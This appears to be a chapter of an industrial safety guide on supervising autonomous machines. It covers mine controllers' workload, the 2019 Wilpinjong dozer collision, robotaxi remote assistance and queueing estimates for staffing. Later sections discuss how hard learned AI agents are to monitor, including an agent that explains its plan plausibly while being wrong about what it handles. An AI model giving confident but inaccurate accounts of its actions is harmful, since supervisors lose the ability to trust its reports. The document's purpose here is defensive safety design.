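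The new requirements may not apply to many general-purpose agents. Under the AI Act, an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if outside assessment is also compulsory. If an agent moves a robot arm and a conventional scanner stops it, the arm would usually not need that assessment, because the agent performs no safety function. The manufacturer could then declare the arm compliant without anyone else examining the agent. Keeping the agent out of the safety functions is still the better design, but much then depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which a buyer should ask to read.

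## Supervising machines from a control room

A site will usually have a person watch its agent even after testing it. In driverless mines, this person is the controller. Controllers keep the trucks moving and can deal with problems that no sensor covers, but they are often busy with another machine when something goes wrong and rarely have time to prevent a collision.

### What a controller does

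At the start of a shift, the controller sets production goals for each excavator and decides which trucks will serve it. The haulage system then generates the individual trips. During the shift, the controller redirects trucks when an excavator breaks down, finds new dumping space when a dump fills up, and answers radio calls. A second person, the builder, draws the roads, dumping points and speed zones in the virtual mine, and workers in the field check that they match the actual site.

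Stopped trucks take up much of the remaining time. A truck that detects spilled rock in its lane waits until someone has inspected the rock and cleared the truck to continue. The truck doesn't store that decision, so someone may have to return to the same spot minutes later. Driverless trucks also queue behind a broken-down truck that human drivers would go around, so a small problem grows if nobody notices it.

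Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that controllers also cannot see the state of the roads and rely on people in the mine to tell them when to slow the trucks. Controllers sometimes had to command a truck to tip its load after the automatic process failed. They had to check the signal lights first, but trucks still tipped on red lights after automation.

### Workload and breaks

One controller at a Western Australian mine described looking after 25 trucks on average, with one builder to help, and called the work "relentless". The controller was one of 25 people Pascoe interviewed for the doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), out of roughly 450 who worked with the driverless trucks. Most interviews lasted between 45 and 90 minutes. Several interviewees described quiet hours followed by a rush of network outages, breakdowns and obstacles,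 so the average of 25 trucks is a poor measure of the workload in the worst hour of a shift.

For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years, spoke informally with more than 100 people, and worked as a controller for five months. Shifts lasted 12 hours. Some controllers at mine sites went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, often because nobody could take over, and several fell asleep at their desks.

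Several controllers who had run both manned and driverless fleets had expected automation to make the job easier, but said their workload had gone up, even though the autonomous control rooms had more staff. Chirgwin listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet and found that the controller was directly responsible for 52, three times as many as any other role. Some of these tasks seemed unnecessary, such as writing reports about events the system had already recorded.

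The evidence that these controllers were overloaded is fairly strong, since observation and interviews agree. The evidence on how much of the load came from automation is weaker, because Chirgwin did not time the same tasks before and after the change. Of 50 controllers interviewed, 38 reported health problems, ranging from headaches to diabetes, but the study had no comparison group and Chirgwin does not claim that the job caused them.

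Chirgwin (2022), in *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, studied ten controllers who ran a fleet of 100 trucks, though not necessarily all on the same shift. The main problems included vigilance, trust in the system and high mental workload. Companies' risk assessments focused on functional safety and injury rates and paid little attention to psychological effects on controllers.

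The number of machines one person can handle depends heavily on the work. At the Northparkes mine, operators supervised underground loaders that drove themselves but needed a person to fill each bucket by remote control. One operator could run four loaders but found it too tiring, so the crews settled on three each.

### Mode errors, misread screens and over-trust

A mode error happens when someone acts as if a machine is in one mode while it is in another. The worker who unknowingly switched a truck to manual in 2014 made this mistake. Some controls make mode errors more likely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a drill rig operated with an Xbox controller, whose buttons do different things in each of three modes. Most of the rig's "up" movements need an upward push, but raising the mast appears to need a downward one. A distinctive sound for each mode would help the operator identify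 the mode without looking away from the work.

The water-cart driver in June 2019 misread the screen. A driver can also fail to find a truck's path on it in time. In January 2015, a light-vehicle driver approaching an intersection saw the lights of a driverless truck and checked the screen for its path. The system had the path, but the screen did not show it at that zoom level. While the driver was zooming out, the truck turned towards the light vehicle. Both vehicles braked and stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

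The clearest case of apparent over-trust is from January 2018. A driverless truck had begun a right turn at an intersection when a light vehicle came from the opposite direction and failed to give way. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle passed less than 10 metres in front of it. The driver did not stop, make an emergency call or report the event, which was discovered in replays of the trucks' data. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone could miss a haul truck at that distance. They infer from a short summary that the driver probably relied on the truck to stop.

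### The Wilpinjong collision

The 2019 collision at Wilpinjong shows how a supervisor can miss an accident that is visible on the screen. The mine's dozers pushed rock along parallel strips called slots. The operator made the first push in each slot by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it by itself for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect. On 27 May, a trainee was running three dozers from a trailer under the supervision of an experienced operator. NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) gives this sequence:

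1. In the morning, a bank of earth separated slot 16 from the area behind it, where a manned excavator was working. By the afternoon, the bank no longer closed off the slot.
2. After lunch, the excavator operator told the trainee and the trainer about the plan to clear loose rock and move south. They did not discuss where each dozer was, and the excavator operator believed that all three were at the southern end.
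3. One dozer was still working in slot 16, further north. Piled-up earth hid it from the excavator operator, who moved past the end of the bank and into the slot.
4. The trainee had been watching a second dozer, then switched to the third, which had stopped pushing, to find out what was wrong.
5. At about 1.40 pm, the dozer in slot 16 reversed into the excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways into the rock face. It then hit the excavator several more times while trying to reach its programmed position.
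6. The excavator operator tried to call the trailer, but the radio channel was busy. By the time the operator got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped by itself.

About 14 seconds passed between the first contact and the stop because the software reacted only after the tracks had slipped for five seconds. The excavator operator had no other way to stop it, according to an earlier notice from the NSW Resources Regulator (2019).

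The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer. A small side panel showed two views from each of the other dozers, including the one about to hit the excavator. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it entirely understandable that a person looking for a fault on one dozer missed the danger from another. Cameras covering the whole area could have helped, but nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with another system.

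The mine had gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018. Its risk assessment did not cover whether the extra machines and movements needed more protection. The assessors had identified collision avoidance as an option, but the mine judged it not reasonably practicable.

The two-stage system the mine later fitted to the excavator gives an alert at 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. The portable stop devices work on all dozers within 400 metres. The system also lets someone override an active stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer. A reviewer should ask who can use that override and what they must check first.

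### Why supervision earns little credit

To prevent an accident, a supervisor has to notice the danger, understand it and stop the machine in time. HSE usually assumes that a person fails 1 time in 10, which would limit the risk reduction from supervision to about a factor of ten. A supervisor is also most likely to be busy when help is most needed. A network outage that strands ten trucks also fills the radio with calls, so the equipment failure makes the supervisor more likely to fail too. After the incident at Wilpinjong, the NSW Resources Regulator told mines to question "soft procedural controls in lieu of hard barriers" wherever they know of alternatives.

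A simple example shows how quickly the supervisor's chances fall. Suppose the supervisor looks at each machine's cameras for four seconds in turn. A person becomes visible in one machine's path ten seconds before a collision. The supervisor takes two seconds to recognise the danger and press stop, and the machine takes three seconds to stop. The supervisor must therefore already be looking at the right machine or turn to it within five seconds:

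share of collisions prevented = (4 + 5) ÷ (4 × number of machines), up to a maximum of 100%

The last column of the table assumes that long radio calls and fault-finding take up half of the supervisor's time.

| Machines watched | Full attention on the screens | Half the time spent on other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 38% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% |
| 10 | 23% | 11% |
| 25 | 9% | 5% |

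To fail only 1 time in 10, this supervisor would have to watch no more than two machines and do nothing else. Even that limit is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the supervisor recognises every danger on the screen, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

Supervision is more useful against slow hazards. If a bottle of solvent stands beside a heater for ten minutes before the vapour ignites, a supervisor with 25 machines would look at the camera showing it about six times. The supervisor still has to recognise the bottle, but time is no longer the main limit.

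### What robotaxis show about remote help

Robotaxi companies mostly avoid continuous supervision by having vehicles request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number of active vehicles per agent is probably lower, since some of the fleet will be charging or parked. The agents answer questions from the vehicles and do not watch them continuously.

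Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute. Concern about taxi drivers' jobs was one reason for the rule, so the ratio was not based on safety alone.

Neither ratio means much unless we also know how often the vehicles need help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often this happens, and all of them declined to answer. The remote workers' powers also differ between companies. Tesla's workers can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Aurora's letter to Markey's office, its workers can only give advice, which the truck follows only if it can find a safe way to do so.

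A human's answer can cause the error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

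Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one had stopped correctly and then followed the agent's answer, which released the stop. A site should treat such an answer like any other signal that can release a stop.

Asking for help works only if the machine detects that it needs help. A network that confidently mistakes a person for a statue will not ask. The machine must also be able to wait safely for the answer. This is harder for a humanoid or a reactor than for a robotaxi, so a site cannot just apply a robotaxi staffing ratio to them.

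### Why learned agents are harder to supervise

A haul truck's display can at least show the lane the truck is about to take, but some of the workers Pascoe interviewed still found it hard to predict where a truck would go after tipping its load. Others saw trucks standing still with a status that didn't explain why. A vision-language-action model may have only its next few movements to display, which gives the supervisor a second or two of warning. A language-model agent can display its next command, but the supervisor also has to know whether that command is safe in the plant's current state.

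An agent can explain its plan, but the explanation comes from the same model as the action. If the agent mistakes solvent for water, it may report that it is moving a bottle of water, an explanation that is clear and matches the movement but is wrong. Even an accurate description doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the trials with ammonia and bleach showed. The supervisor needs the camera image and the sensor readings as well as the agent's account of them.

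Supervision also becomes harder as agents improve. Twenty-five machines run for a total of 300 machine-hours in a 12-hour shift. At one dangerous command per 100 machine-hours, the supervisor would face about three per shift and would probably stay alert. If that rate fell a hundredfold, the supervisor would face one in about 33 shifts. The site would be much safer, but the supervisor would have little practice at catching dangerous commands and good reason to expect that nothing was wrong.

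### Displays, staffing, approvals and training

The supervisor's display should show each machine's mode, its next action and whatever could make it start moving. This information should come from the machine's controller or the gateway, because the agent may be wrong about its own state. People beside the machine need the same information from lights or sounds on the machine. When a person comes near a machine, the display should bring that machine to the front, even if the supervisor has selected another one.

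Too many alarms can cause operators to miss critical ones. At Northparkes, operators had to acknowledge so many minor fault messages that at least one operator failed to react to a critical message. The mine then reduced the number of alarms. It also used the loaders' laser scanners to change the colour of the display when a loader was near a wall and to brake automatically if necessary, so the operator no longer had to judge the distance from the camera image.

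A site should set the number of machines per supervisor by measuring how long they wait for help. Suppose each of 25 machines needs help once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes on average. The supervisor is then busy for 37.5 minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request:

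share of time busy ÷ share of time free × average length of a request

0.625 ÷ 0.375 × 3 minutes = 5 minutes

With 35 machines, the wait rises to 21 minutes. It is even longer when requests arrive in bunches, as they do in mines. The site should therefore base the limit on its busiest hours and include breaks and radio calls in the measurements. It can also stage harmless test events during normal shifts to measure how many the supervisor notices. If the response is too slow, some machines should wait in a safe state until the supervisor has time for them.

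For the few irreversible steps that need a person's approval, the screen should show the original image and ask the person to identify the object or valve, since "Which valve is this?" takes more thought than "Is this valve 21?" If the person answers "not sure" or doesn't answer, the machine must stay in its safe state. Interlocks should still apply after approval, because the person may be wrong, as the agent in Michigan was.

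Controllers need training before they take charge of machines, but Chirgwin found that experienced controllers often waited two or three months for training on new systems. Companies also kept controllers out of courses to avoid losing production. At Lake Vermont, a coal mine, operators started by supervising two dozers each and worked up to four. A site with learned agents could also increase the number of machines per operator gradually, and could repeat part of the training after each major model change, since experience with the old model may lead operators to expect the wrong behaviour from the new one.

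People who work beside the machine need training too. They should know what its sensors miss, how far it travels before it stops, and which switch makes it safe to approach. They also need a stop device that works without a radio call, because they may notice a danger before anyone in the control room does. Supervisors can check whether workers trust the machines too much by searching the logs for times when someone passed close in front of one, as in the January 2018 replay. They can then discuss those cases with the crew before a collision happens.
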